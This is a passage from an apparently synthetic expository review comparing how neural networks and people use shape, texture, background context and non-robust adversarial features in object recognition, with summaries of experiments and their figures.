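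Less drastic changes to the training pictures also affect texture bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that randomly altering pictures during training (data augmentation) affected this bias more than the choice of architecture did. One common method crops a random piece of each picture and enlarges it. Small pieces often show fur or metal without the outline of the animal or vehicle, so the network has to learn from the surface. Milder cropping, together with colour changes, noise and blur, produced networks that chose shape over texture in most pictures where the two conflicted.

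### Local contour and global shape

"Shape" can mean the curve of an ear or the layout of a whole animal, and a network might use the curve without the layout. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They first showed VGG-19 a set of 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of another object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples.

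The network's top prediction matched the shape for five pictures and the texture for four. Between those two categories alone, texture had the higher probability for 23 pictures and shape for 17. This is a slim majority for texture, though the later *Configural relations* paper summarises the result as classification by texture. The difference between kinds of object was much larger, with shape more probable for 14 of 20 artefacts but only 3 of 20 animals.

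Baker and colleagues then took silhouettes that networks classified correctly and altered them in two ways. In one set, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28 per cent, while the networks gave the same labels as before. In the other set, they kept the overall shape and changed the contour at a fine scale. People had no difficulty with these, but the networks no longer classified them correctly.

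In a 2020 follow-up, Baker and colleagues retrained CNNs to tell circles from squares and then showed them squares built from small curves and circles built from small corners. The networks classified these figures by their small elements. Training with varied elements made the networks classify by overall shape more often, but further tests suggested that they still were not using the arrangement of the elements.

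CNNs do seem able to learn some spatial relations. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that networks can combine small features into larger ones when the pictures contain little texture, as sketches do. Even then, letting the network's features cover more than 47×47 pixels, or about 4 to 5 per cent of the picture, made little difference.

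### The dispute over texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test on several grounds. The transferred texture also carries colours and pieces of contour. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background too, and because a CNN pools evidence from the whole picture, it gets more evidence of texture than of shape. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. The last objection is reasonable, but Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the conflict test with written names, so we don't know how much the icons mattered.

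Burgert and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy fell when they weakened one kind of information. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut pictures into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid disrupted local shape too. To weaken texture, they smoothed surfaces but kept strong edges. They also removed colour. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the altered pictures, and this time people chose from written names. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

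| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Weaker texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. The 6×6 column shows that texture alone is not enough for the basic ResNet-50, because shuffling leaves the texture within each piece intact. But comparing the columns is risky, since a network could lose more accuracy in the 6×6 column partly because the shuffle changed the pictures more. By the paper's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, whereas the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The shuffle also creates false edges where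 unrelated pieces meet.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues asked which cue a network follows when two cues conflict, while Burgert and colleagues asked which cue it can do without. So a network might follow elephant skin when it is visible and still recognise most elephants from smoothed photographs. The papers also define texture and shape differently. One counts a crowd of bottles as texture, although each bottle has a local shape. Burgert's finding that the basic ResNet-50 depends on small-scale structure agrees well with Baker's experiments on silhouettes.

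The table also shows that people lost almost no accuracy when the picture was a jumble of nine pieces, which broke up the object's outline. Each piece was about 75 pixels wide and could contain a whole head or wheel. People therefore don't need to recover an object's complete outline to classify it, at least when they choose from 16 familiar categories.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the formula for shape bias as well as the pictures. A network that identifies the shape in 8 per cent of pictures and the texture in 2 per cent has a shape bias of 80 per cent, the same as a network that identifies them in 80 and 20 per cent. A rise in shape bias may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at recognising textures.

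The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are allowed. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose any of their categories, they identified the shape in 4 per cent of the cue-conflict pictures on average and the texture in 21 per cent. When the same networks had to choose from a restricted list for the same pictures, the averages were 20 and 30 per cent. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second.

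People also find many of the textures hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict pictures and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People may therefore prefer shape partly because they could not identify some textures after the style transfer. I doubt that this explains most of a 96 per cent preference, but it makes the figure weaker evidence that people ignore texture.

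Kim and colleagues' own test shows shape and texture in separate pictures. For each picture, they find the rank *r* of the right category among all of the network's guesses and score it 1/*r*, so second place scores 0.5. They then average the shape and texture scores separately. Texture contributed 49 per cent of a standard ResNet-50's combined score, compared with a texture preference of 77 per cent on the cue-conflict pictures. This result also depends on the choice of pictures, which came from ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries.

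### Same pieces, different animal

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, test shape recognition without setting shape against texture. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form one animal in the first picture and a different animal in the second, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores only if it classifies both pictures correctly, which would happen by chance in 1 of 81 cases because there are nine categories. A network can't raise this score by becoming worse at recognising textures.

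Scores varied widely among the 86 trained networks. ResNet-50 got both pictures right for 16.7 per cent of the pairs. Networks that can see only small patches scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, which suggests that the joins between the pieces do not reveal the answer. The best networks came close to people. Training may matter, since two transformers of the same size with similar ImageNet accuracy scored 23.6 per cent when trained on category labels and 77.8 per cent when trained to match pictures with text (SigLIP).

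Training on stylised pictures raised networks' shape bias a lot but hardly changed their anagram scores. The same was true of adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it. Kim and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised shape bias on the cue-conflict test without making networks better at recognising shapes. So a network can rely less on texture without learning how an animal's parts fit together.

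Doshi and colleagues studied how one of the better networks, a transformer called DINOv2, solved the anagrams. They restricted each patch of the image to exchanging information with patches one or two steps away. Doing this in the middle layers sharply reduced the anagram score, while blocking the nearby patches and leaving the distant ones made little difference. The network apparently compares distant parts of the picture before classifying it.

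### Outlines made of fragments

People can recognise a pan from a drawing that is missing most of its outline. This depends on contour integration, the joining of separate pieces of edge into a continuous contour. Contour integration probably also helps people segment scenes, where other objects often hide parts of an object's edge.

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested contour integration in 50 people and 1,038 networks. They replaced the contours of everyday objects with dots or with short lines that followed the contour, and varied the number of these fragments. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose from 12 categories. They were still right about half the time with 35 per cent of the fragments.

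Most networks did badly, especially those with no training on fragmented pictures. The curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to their results imply an accuracy of about 83 per cent for people with all the fragments, 44 per cent for networks with some of this training, and 15 per cent for networks without it. Chance was about 8 per cent. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model for text and images, came close to people without extra training.

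People did better with lines than with dots, because the direction of a line indicates where the contour goes next. On average, networks also did better with lines, but by a smaller margin, which was larger in networks trained on more pictures. The amount of training data also correlated strongly with overall accuracy (0.81), while architecture mattered comparatively little. Lonnqvist and colleagues infer that networks can learn contour integration from enough data and do not need special connections for it.

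They then trained small ResNets on ImageNet pictures together with fragmented versions. These networks got better at recognising fragmented objects and slightly worse at ordinary colour pictures, and they developed a stronger shape bias than a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet. This supports the claim that training on fragments increases shape bias. It is less certain that contour integration causes the increase, because fragmented pictures contain hardly any texture, and that alone might produce the effect.

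### Large models

On the original cue-conflict test, the largest networks show far more shape bias than ResNet-50, which scored 22 per cent. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported a shape bias of 87 per cent for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned image generators into classifiers by testing which category's description best explained a picture. One of these generators, Google's Imagen, reached 99 per cent, slightly higher than people.

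Models that answer questions about pictures in words are less consistent. Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) found that changing only the wording of the question could move such a model's shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent. The measured shape bias can also depend on the method of averaging. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) generally reports the median of the shape biases for the separate categories, which can differ from the shape bias calculated from all the pictures together.

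Models trained with language often rely more on shape. CLIP had the most human-like profile in Burgert's experiment, and SigLIP was among the best at anagrams. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift from texture to shape when language guides the training of image classifiers. But language isn't necessary, because DINOv2 learned from images alone and still did well on the anagrams.

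Older ImageNet-trained CNNs do prefer texture on the test that Geirhos and colleagues designed, but this isn't true of neural networks in general, and even for ResNet-50 the size of the preference depends heavily on the test. The evidence that many ordinary CNNs neglect the arrangement of an object's parts is stronger, because it comes from scrambled silhouettes and anagrams as well as cue conflict.

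### What a preference for shape shows about segmentation

Classifying an object by its outline requires separating the object from its surroundings at least roughly, but it does not require a separate stage that finishes this first. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent when its training images changed but its layers did not. If a network can gain a preference for shape in this way, the same preference in people is poor evidence that they segment objects before classifying them.

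Segmentation can, however, raise a shape-bias score without changing the classifier, because it leaves less texture in the picture. Doshi and colleagues tested their 86 networks on cue-conflict pictures from which the texture outside the object had been removed. Shape bias rose substantially across the networks. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as the gain other networks got from training on stylised pictures. People who discard the background would have the same advantage, so segmentation may explain some of the difference between people and networks on the original test.

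But discarding the background can't fully explain why people prefer shape. Geirhos and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with silhouettes cut from texture pictures and placed on white, so all of the texture was inside the outline. The networks' preference for texture weakened, as expected if the background had contributed to it. People still preferred shape, although there was no background texture to discard, so they must have given the outline more weight than the surface while or after separating the object from the background.

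Shape bias also poorly predicts whether a network ignores the background. Across the networks that Doshi and colleagues tested, its correlation with reliance on the foreground was only 0.32. The anagram score correlated much more strongly, at 0.76, even though the anagrams have plain grey backgrounds with nothing misleading to ignore. Networks that are good at relating the parts of an object may also be better at telling which parts belong to it, but the correlation can't establish this because the networks also differed in size and training data.

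## How far networks and people rely on the background

Segmentation should offer the best protection against misleading backgrounds. If people discarded the background before classifying an object, they would recognise a zebra as easily in a living room as on a plain. A network that classifies the whole picture at once lacks this protection, so the segment-first hypothesis predicts that changing the background will change a network's answers but not a person's.

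### Exchanging backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested networks on ImageNet-9, a collection of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They made several altered versions of each picture. Some showed only the background, with a rectangle around the object cut out and the hole filled with copies of a strip from the rest of the picture. For others, they used a program to trace the object's outline, then pasted the object onto the background of another picture, taken either from the same category or from a random one.

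Pasting leaves rough edges and other traces that could lower accuracy by themselves. Both kinds of combination have these traces, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's category. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent, and chance is about 11%.

| Test pictures | Trained on the nine categories | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.3 | 96.2 |
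| Background alone | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Object on a background from its own category | 89.9 | 82.3 |
| Object on a background from a random category | 75.6 | 76.3 |

A mismatched background lowered the first network's accuracy by 14.3 percentage points and the second's by 6.0. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet helped so much. Training with finer categories made the drop only slightly smaller, and training on more pictures of the same categories hardly changed it. The accuracy figures for backgrounds alone may be a little too high, because the filled rectangle can reveal the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23 per cent of the backgrounds correctly.

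In the most quoted result, 87.5 per cent of the objects could be paired with some background that made the network answer with the background's category. This figure comes from searching many backgrounds for one that works, so it describes a worst case rather than a typical error rate. Xiao and colleagues also estimated that a network needed the background to classify about 35 per cent of the original pictures. They counted pictures that the network classified correctly in their original form but got wrong when the object was placed on a random background. The new background or the pasting may have caused some of those errors, in which case the estimate is too high.

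Networks can learn to ignore backgrounds without first removing them. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on pictures with mismatched backgrounds rose by 17.3 percentage points and its accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to about 15 per cent, though it did somewhat worse on the original photographs. The researchers had to segment the pictures to make the training set, but the trained network had no segmentation step.

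### Adding noise to the object or the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten categories, with a mask for each object, and added random noise either to the object or to everything else. If noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background, the network presumably relies more on the object.

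Some networks tolerate noise better than others, so the raw difference in accuracy can mislead. Moayeri and colleagues divided it by the largest difference possible for a network with the same average accuracy:

relative foreground sensitivity = (*b* − *f*) ÷ (2 × min(*m*, 1 − *m*))

Here *b* is accuracy with noise on the background, *f* is accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), and *m* is the average of the two. For example, if *b* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.7, *m* is 0.8 and the result is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. Accuracies of 0.6 and 0.4 differ by the same amount but give only 0.2, because two accuracies that average 0.5 can differ by more than two that average 0.8. A negative value means that noise on the background lowered accuracy more than noise on the object did.

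On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. But some accurate networks were more sensitive to background noise in a surprising number of pictures, especially those of ships and birds. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of all the groups, far below ordinary ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes ResNets use the background more.

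This conclusion needs some care, because the measure is relative and would also fall if adversarial training mainly helped a network tolerate noise on the object. Still, Xiao and colleagues found that such training did not reduce the accuracy lost when objects in ImageNet-9 were placed on mismatched backgrounds. Resistance to tiny changes in an image evidently differs from resistance to misleading backgrounds.

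### Bird feeders classified as hummingbirds

Both these tests use artificial pictures. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) looked for spurious features in ordinary photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a network choose a category when the object is absent.

Their method uses the last layer of a ResNet-50, which computes each category's score as a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers. For each category, they looked for patterns in how the weighted numbers varied across the training pictures. One pattern for "hummingbird" was strong in pictures with a red bird feeder, which was fully visible in about 15 per cent of the hummingbird training pictures. For each pattern, they generated an image that made it as strong as possible, and a person checked whether this image and the most typical photographs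 showed something other than the object. A second person reviewed the choices. They found 322 spurious features in 230 categories.

As a check, Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs from the web that contained the spurious feature but not the object. Four ImageNet networks classified empty bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, eucalyptus leaves as koalas and jets of water as fireboats. An empty feeder may be an unfair test, because the network must choose from 1,000 categories that might not include a right answer. The networks failed more clearly on photographs of bees on a feeder, which they classified as hummingbirds even though ImageNet has a category for bees.

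A segmentation mask could separate a bee from the feeder or a koala from the leaves, but it would keep the graffiti on a freight car.

### Larger models

CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures, rely less on some spurious features than ordinary classifiers do. *From What to How* (2025) reports this for a test that includes 50 of the features found by Neuhaus and colleagues, and also finds that larger CLIP models do better. But backgrounds still affect them. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, in pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, CLIP recognised 88.3 per cent of waterbirds over water and 70.1 per cent of those over land.

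Wang and colleagues (2024) designed CounterAnimal to find such weaknesses in natural photographs. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it shows 45 kinds of animal in common surroundings and in uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. Every CLIP model compared in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* was more than 5 percentage points less accurate on the photographs with uncommon surroundings.

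However, the two sets of photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. For some models, the gap stayed at about 6 or 10 points even after masking removed the background, so the background can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the gap to unusual viewpoints, differences in size and confusion between similar animals. CounterAnimal is therefore a realistic test of recognition in unusual places, but it gives a poor estimate of how much the background contributes.

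Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, went back to pasted pictures to control for these differences. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with plausible background, and pasted in objects from 918 categories. They also measured how different each new object's category was from the original's. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each category, and categories that look alike tend to have similar lists. The researchers averaged the differences between these lists over ten networks. By this measure, a hen is close to other birds and far from a television.

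All 35 models tested, including CLIP, became less accurate as this distance grew, losing between about 9 and 19 points from the nearest to the farthest objects. With some indoor and street backgrounds, though, accuracy rose with distance. Six representative models also classified 13.3 per cent of the empty backgrounds correctly on average, compared with the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 categories.

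Some of these errors occurred even though the network had found the object. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer patch by patch and found pictures in which many patches pointed to the right category but the final answer was wrong. The right category was almost always among the network's top five. They then tried a rule that, when the top two categories were close, could promote the second if its patches formed a more compact cluster. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. They chose the rule on the same pictures, so it might do less well on others. But the result suggests that grouping neighbouring patches can help after a network has begun to classify them, whereas the segment-first hypothesis puts grouping before classification. In most of the additional errors at larger distances, few patches pointed to the object.

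### People and objects in unlikely places

Psychologists studied how backgrounds affect people long before these networks existed. In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) gave 96 students the name of an object, then showed them a line drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds. The students next saw a pattern of lines with a dot marking one place, and said whether the named object had been there.

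Students missed 24.9 per cent of objects that were where one would expect them, such as a fire hydrant on a pavement. They missed 45.0 per cent of objects that were in an unlikely scene, in the wrong position, floating, the wrong size, or crossed by lines from the background. Of these changes, only the crossing lines did not make objects harder to detect. A hydrant on top of a mailbox in a street was as hard to detect as one in a kitchen, so the general type of scene was not the only thing that mattered. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, likewise found that people recognised objects faster and more accurately when the objects were properly arranged.

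An odd object did not make the normal objects around it harder to detect. For example, a sofa floating above a street did not make it harder to detect a hydrant on the pavement below. This suggests that the students understood the scene well enough, and that the scene interfered with detecting the object that didn't fit.

### Seeing or guessing

People who have glimpsed a living room may say "yes" to "sofa" without having seen one. To allow for such guesses, Biederman and colleagues used a standard measure of sensitivity called *d*′, which compares hits with false alarms (saying "yes" when the object was not at the marked place):

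*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes about 0.84. Sensitivity fell from 1.62 for normal objects to 0.54 for objects that were odd in three ways.

Hollingworth and Henderson (1998) objected to how this calculation treated false alarms, as Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, explains. People gave more false alarms when the named object suited the scene, but the original analysis averaged all the false alarms together. Invented figures show why this matters:

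| | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ with separate false alarms | *d*′ with averaged false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object suits the scene | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| Object does not suit the scene | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.78 |

People could see objects that fit a scene and objects that don't equally well, yet still say "yes" more often when the object's name suits the scene. Averaging the false alarms across both kinds of object would make this bias look like a difference in perception. When Hollingworth and Henderson kept the false alarms separate, the advantage for fitting objects disappeared. It was also absent when people chose between two objects that both fit the scene or both didn't. Hollingworth and Henderson concluded that people identify objects independently of the scene.

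In reply, Davenport and Potter (2004) pasted objects into 28 colour photographs and showed each picture for 80 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled pattern. People typed what the object was, so there was no suggested name to say "yes" to. Nobody saw an object or a background twice. People named 82 per cent of the objects correctly in fitting scenes and 68 per cent in unfitting ones. The objects also affected how well people named the backgrounds, with 70 per cent correct when the object fitted and 54 per cent when it didn't.

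People do not seem to have simply guessed from the scene, which would often have led them to type "sofa" on seeing a zebra in a living room. This kind of error occurred in only one of 168 trials with unfitting objects, and Davenport and Potter corrected the scores for it. But the correction does not cover subtler guesses, such as working out from a fireplace that a low brown shape is a sofa, which would be right only when the object fitted the scene. Each experiment also had just 12 participants.

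Another group named 91 per cent of the objects when they appeared alone on white. Even a fitting background therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about 9 points, and an unfitting one by a further 14. Davenport and Potter suggest that isolated objects benefit from a clear contour, in which case the 9-point drop would come from the difficulty of separating the object from its surroundings. Strict segmentation should have prevented the further 14-point drop.

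Davenport (2007) found that people also named two neighbouring objects more accurately when both belonged in the same setting, whether or not the background suited them.

### People and networks on the same pictures

People in Davenport and Potter's experiment lost 14 points, which happens to match the loss of the ResNet-50 trained on nine categories. The tasks differed, though, because people only glimpsed the picture and could type any word, while the network had the whole picture and chose from nine answers. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made a more direct comparison by giving people and networks the same pictures. One collection, from an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, had objects from 55 categories pasted into fitting and unfitting photographs. People saw a box marking the object's location for one second, then saw the picture for 200 milliseconds and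 typed a word.

The table shows people's accuracy in per cent. Sizes are in degrees of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length is about 2 degrees wide).

| Size of the object | Original photograph | Minimal surroundings | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 56.0 | 10.1 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| 1.75–2.25 | 66.8 | 38.9 | 48.6 | 22.3 |
| 3.5–4.5 | 78.9 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 38.8 |
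| 7–9 | 88.7 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 59.0 |

People scored 12 to 27 points lower when the scene didn't fit the object than when it did, even though they knew in advance where the object would be. Averaged over the four sizes, the drop was about 20 points for people, 33 and 35 for two networks built to use context (CRTNet and CATNet), 9 for a standard object detector (Faster R-CNN), and 3 for a DenseNet that received little more than the object itself. People were thus in the middle, and the size of a network's drop depended largely on how its designers let it use the surroundings.

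In a second collection, made with a simulated apartment, Bomatter and colleagues lifted objects into the air, enlarged them or put them in unlikely rooms. These changes lowered accuracy for both people and CRTNet, particularly with small objects. People did much worse with small objects floating in an unlikely place than with small objects surrounded by plain grey or noise. Across 12 conditions, CRTNet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89. A version of CRTNet that relied only on the object reached the same correlation, so this figure isn't good evidence that CRTNet and people use context in the same way.

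In these results, backgrounds mislead people as well as networks. Xiao and colleagues say their networks appear to rely on backgrounds more than people do, but they did not test people. The main difference may be the conditions that produce errors. People made these errors after seeing pictures for 80 to 200 milliseconds, whereas networks make them with every pixel available throughout the calculation. Testing people on the same mismatched pictures with unlimited time would show how much the backgrounds still reduce their accuracy.

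### When using the background is reasonable

A background can be useful evidence. Suppose a blurred object in a kitchen is either a toaster or a mailbox, and toasters are 50 times as common as mailboxes in kitchens. An observer using Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the odds from the object's appearance. If the blurred shape fits a mailbox five times as well as a toaster, the combined odds are still 50 ÷ 5, or 10 to 1, in favour of a toaster. This observer will be wrong about the rare blurred mailbox in a kitchen but right more often overall than one who ignores the background. If the object is clear enough to fit a mailbox 10,000 times as well, the odds become 200 to 1 in favour of a mailbox, and the kitchen no longer matters much.

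Context should therefore help most when the object is hard to see. People's results in the table above fit this, since the advantage of the original photograph over minimal surroundings falls from 46 points for the smallest objects to 11 for the largest. Bomatter and colleagues built a similar rule into CRTNet, which makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object with its surroundings. The final prediction weights the first by the network's confidence in it, *p*, and the second by 1 − *p*.

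Using the background becomes an error when a system gives it too much weight, or when the link between background and object holds only in the training pictures. For example, a bird feeder is decent evidence for a hummingbird half hidden behind it, but a network that still labels the picture "hummingbird" when a bee is clearly visible on the feeder is giving the feeder too much weight. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures may not reveal the problem, since the same links usually hold there.

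### Could context act after classification?

Backgrounds change what people report, so the strictest version of the segment-first hypothesis is false, at least as an account of the whole process leading to an answer.

A defender of the segment-first account could reply that context affects a later decision, after people have separated the object from the background and compared it alone with objects in memory. If the comparison leaves several candidates, such as a sofa and a large suitcase, people use what they know about the scene to choose between them. A separate process would have to recognise the scene at the same time, which is plausible given how well people name backgrounds they have seen for 80 milliseconds. Hollingworth and Henderson's results favour this view. Davenport and Potter's results count against the idea that people recognise objects and scenes completely independently,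 but they don't show whether the scene changed how people saw the object or how they interpreted an incomplete view of it.

The reply is consistent with segmentation coming before classification, but it weakens segmentation as an explanation of robustness. If the background can influence the final choice, it can also mislead people, even after they have segmented the object. People would then be robust because they give the scene limited weight when they can see the object clearly, and a system without a segmentation stage could in principle learn to do the same. It is hard to tell from accuracy alone when the scene has its effect. Measuring how soon brain responses to an object begin to depend on its background would test this more directly.

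## Adversarial images and what people see in them

Unlike backgrounds, some features that mislead networks are too faint for people to notice. In a well-known example, a network correctly classified a photograph of a panda, but classified it as a gibbon after researchers changed the pixels very slightly. If adversarial perturbations like this one don't affect people, then people and networks must use different features.

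An algorithm finds a perturbation by calculating how a slight change in each pixel would affect the network's probability for some wrong category. It then adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises that probability, and repeats. A limit called ε (epsilon) keeps the result close to the original image. If ε is 8, no colour value may change by more than 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

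### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many perturbations work by changing features that really do predict the category. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. In the simplest case there are two categories, say cats and dogs, and the label *y* is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

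E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over all images. The product is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign, so a useful feature tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that the rules allow:

E[inf *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here "inf" means the lowest value that any allowed δ can produce for that image. A non-robust feature can be useful on ordinary pictures, but a small, well-chosen change makes it indicate the wrong category.

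Suppose a faint pattern covers 10,000 pixels, which are on average half a level brighter than usual in pictures of cats and half a level darker in pictures of dogs. Each pixel also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 20 levels, so nobody could see the pattern. But this variation mostly cancels out when all the pixels are added up, and the total correlates with the label at about 0.93. If an attacker darkens every pixel of a cat picture by one level, the total drops from 5,000 above normal to 5,000 below it. If the attacker also brightens every pixel of the dog pictures by one level, the average in the second formula is −0.93. If the pixels had differed from normal by 50 levels instead of half a level, the attack would have shifted the total by only 2 per cent.

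*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives that when a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, as this one is, its robust usefulness equals its ordinary usefulness minus ε times its sensitivity to the worst perturbation of size 1. In the example, that is 0.93 − 1 × 1.86 = −0.93. Goh also looked for useful, non-robust features in CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks. None of the basic patterns in these pictures was clearly both useful and non-robust, but adding up many of the non-robust ones produced a feature that was both.

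Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes an attacker is allowed to make. The single pixel that Malhotra and colleagues added is non-robust if the attacker can repaint any one pixel, but it could well be robust if the attacker can only shift each colour value by a level or two.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To find out whether ordinary photographs contain useful, non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets from which a network could learn the right categories in almost no other way:

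1. They took a photograph, for example of a dog, and chose a target category for it, such as "cat".
2. They computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary trained network classify the photograph as a cat.
3. They labelled the result "cat", although to a person it still showed a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures and labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

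In one version, they chose the target at random for each picture. In the other, each category had a fixed target, so every dog might become a "cat". The table gives the new network's percentage accuracy on unaltered photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad categories. Chance accuracy is 10 or 11 per cent.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
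|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row has the lowest figures but is the most informative. In that version, images that looked like dogs were always labelled "cat" in training, so a network that learned only the visible features would have called the dogs in the test "cats" and got nearly everything wrong. The network was right 43.7 per cent of the time, so it must often have followed the faint patterns instead.

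Ordinary photographs therefore contain non-robust pixel-level patterns that predict the category, and networks learn them even though nobody planted them. These patterns may not be spurious. Unlike a pixel planted in pictures of aeroplanes, they might come from a real feature of the object, such as the fine structure of fur. The experiment also doesn't show where in the picture the patterns are, and masking out the background would not remove any inside the object's outline.

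In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build training pictures that mainly contained the features this network relied on. An ordinary network trained on these pictures was much harder to fool than one trained on the original photographs. The network trained on the new pictures had no segmentation step, so removing non-robust features from its training pictures was enough to protect it somewhat.

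Perturbations computed for one network often fool others too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the pictures with fixed wrong labels. The architectures that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original network, as one would expect if the networks share non-robust features.

### Objections to the experiment

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied to several comments on this work in the online journal Distill. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), they say they never meant that all perturbations exploit useful features. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed perturbations that fool one network, do not transfer to others, and teach a new network nothing about real photographs. Engstrom and colleagues accept that these are "bugs", but argue that fixing them would not remove the perturbations that do exploit useful features.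 *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and describes adversarial bugs as blind spots in a particular set of weights.

Goh found that robust features can leak into the version with random labels. A perturbation towards "cat" can add a trace of a robust cat feature, which a new network can learn from. The figures of 63.3 and 87.9 per cent may therefore be partly due to robust features. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed labels to prevent this, because the robust features in those pictures point strongly to the wrong category.

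The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature also has a flaw. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the definition, even though all of its usefulness comes from the robust part. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but say that such mixtures cannot explain their results, because a network trained on fixed wrong labels would have linked the robust part to the wrong category and then failed on the unaltered photographs.

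Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was merely copying the old one through its labels, which is called distillation. The reply is that copying would help with new photographs only if the copied features predicted their categories. This seems right, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on those features in an unaltered picture, where the visible features indicate the same category.

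### Guessing what a machine would answer

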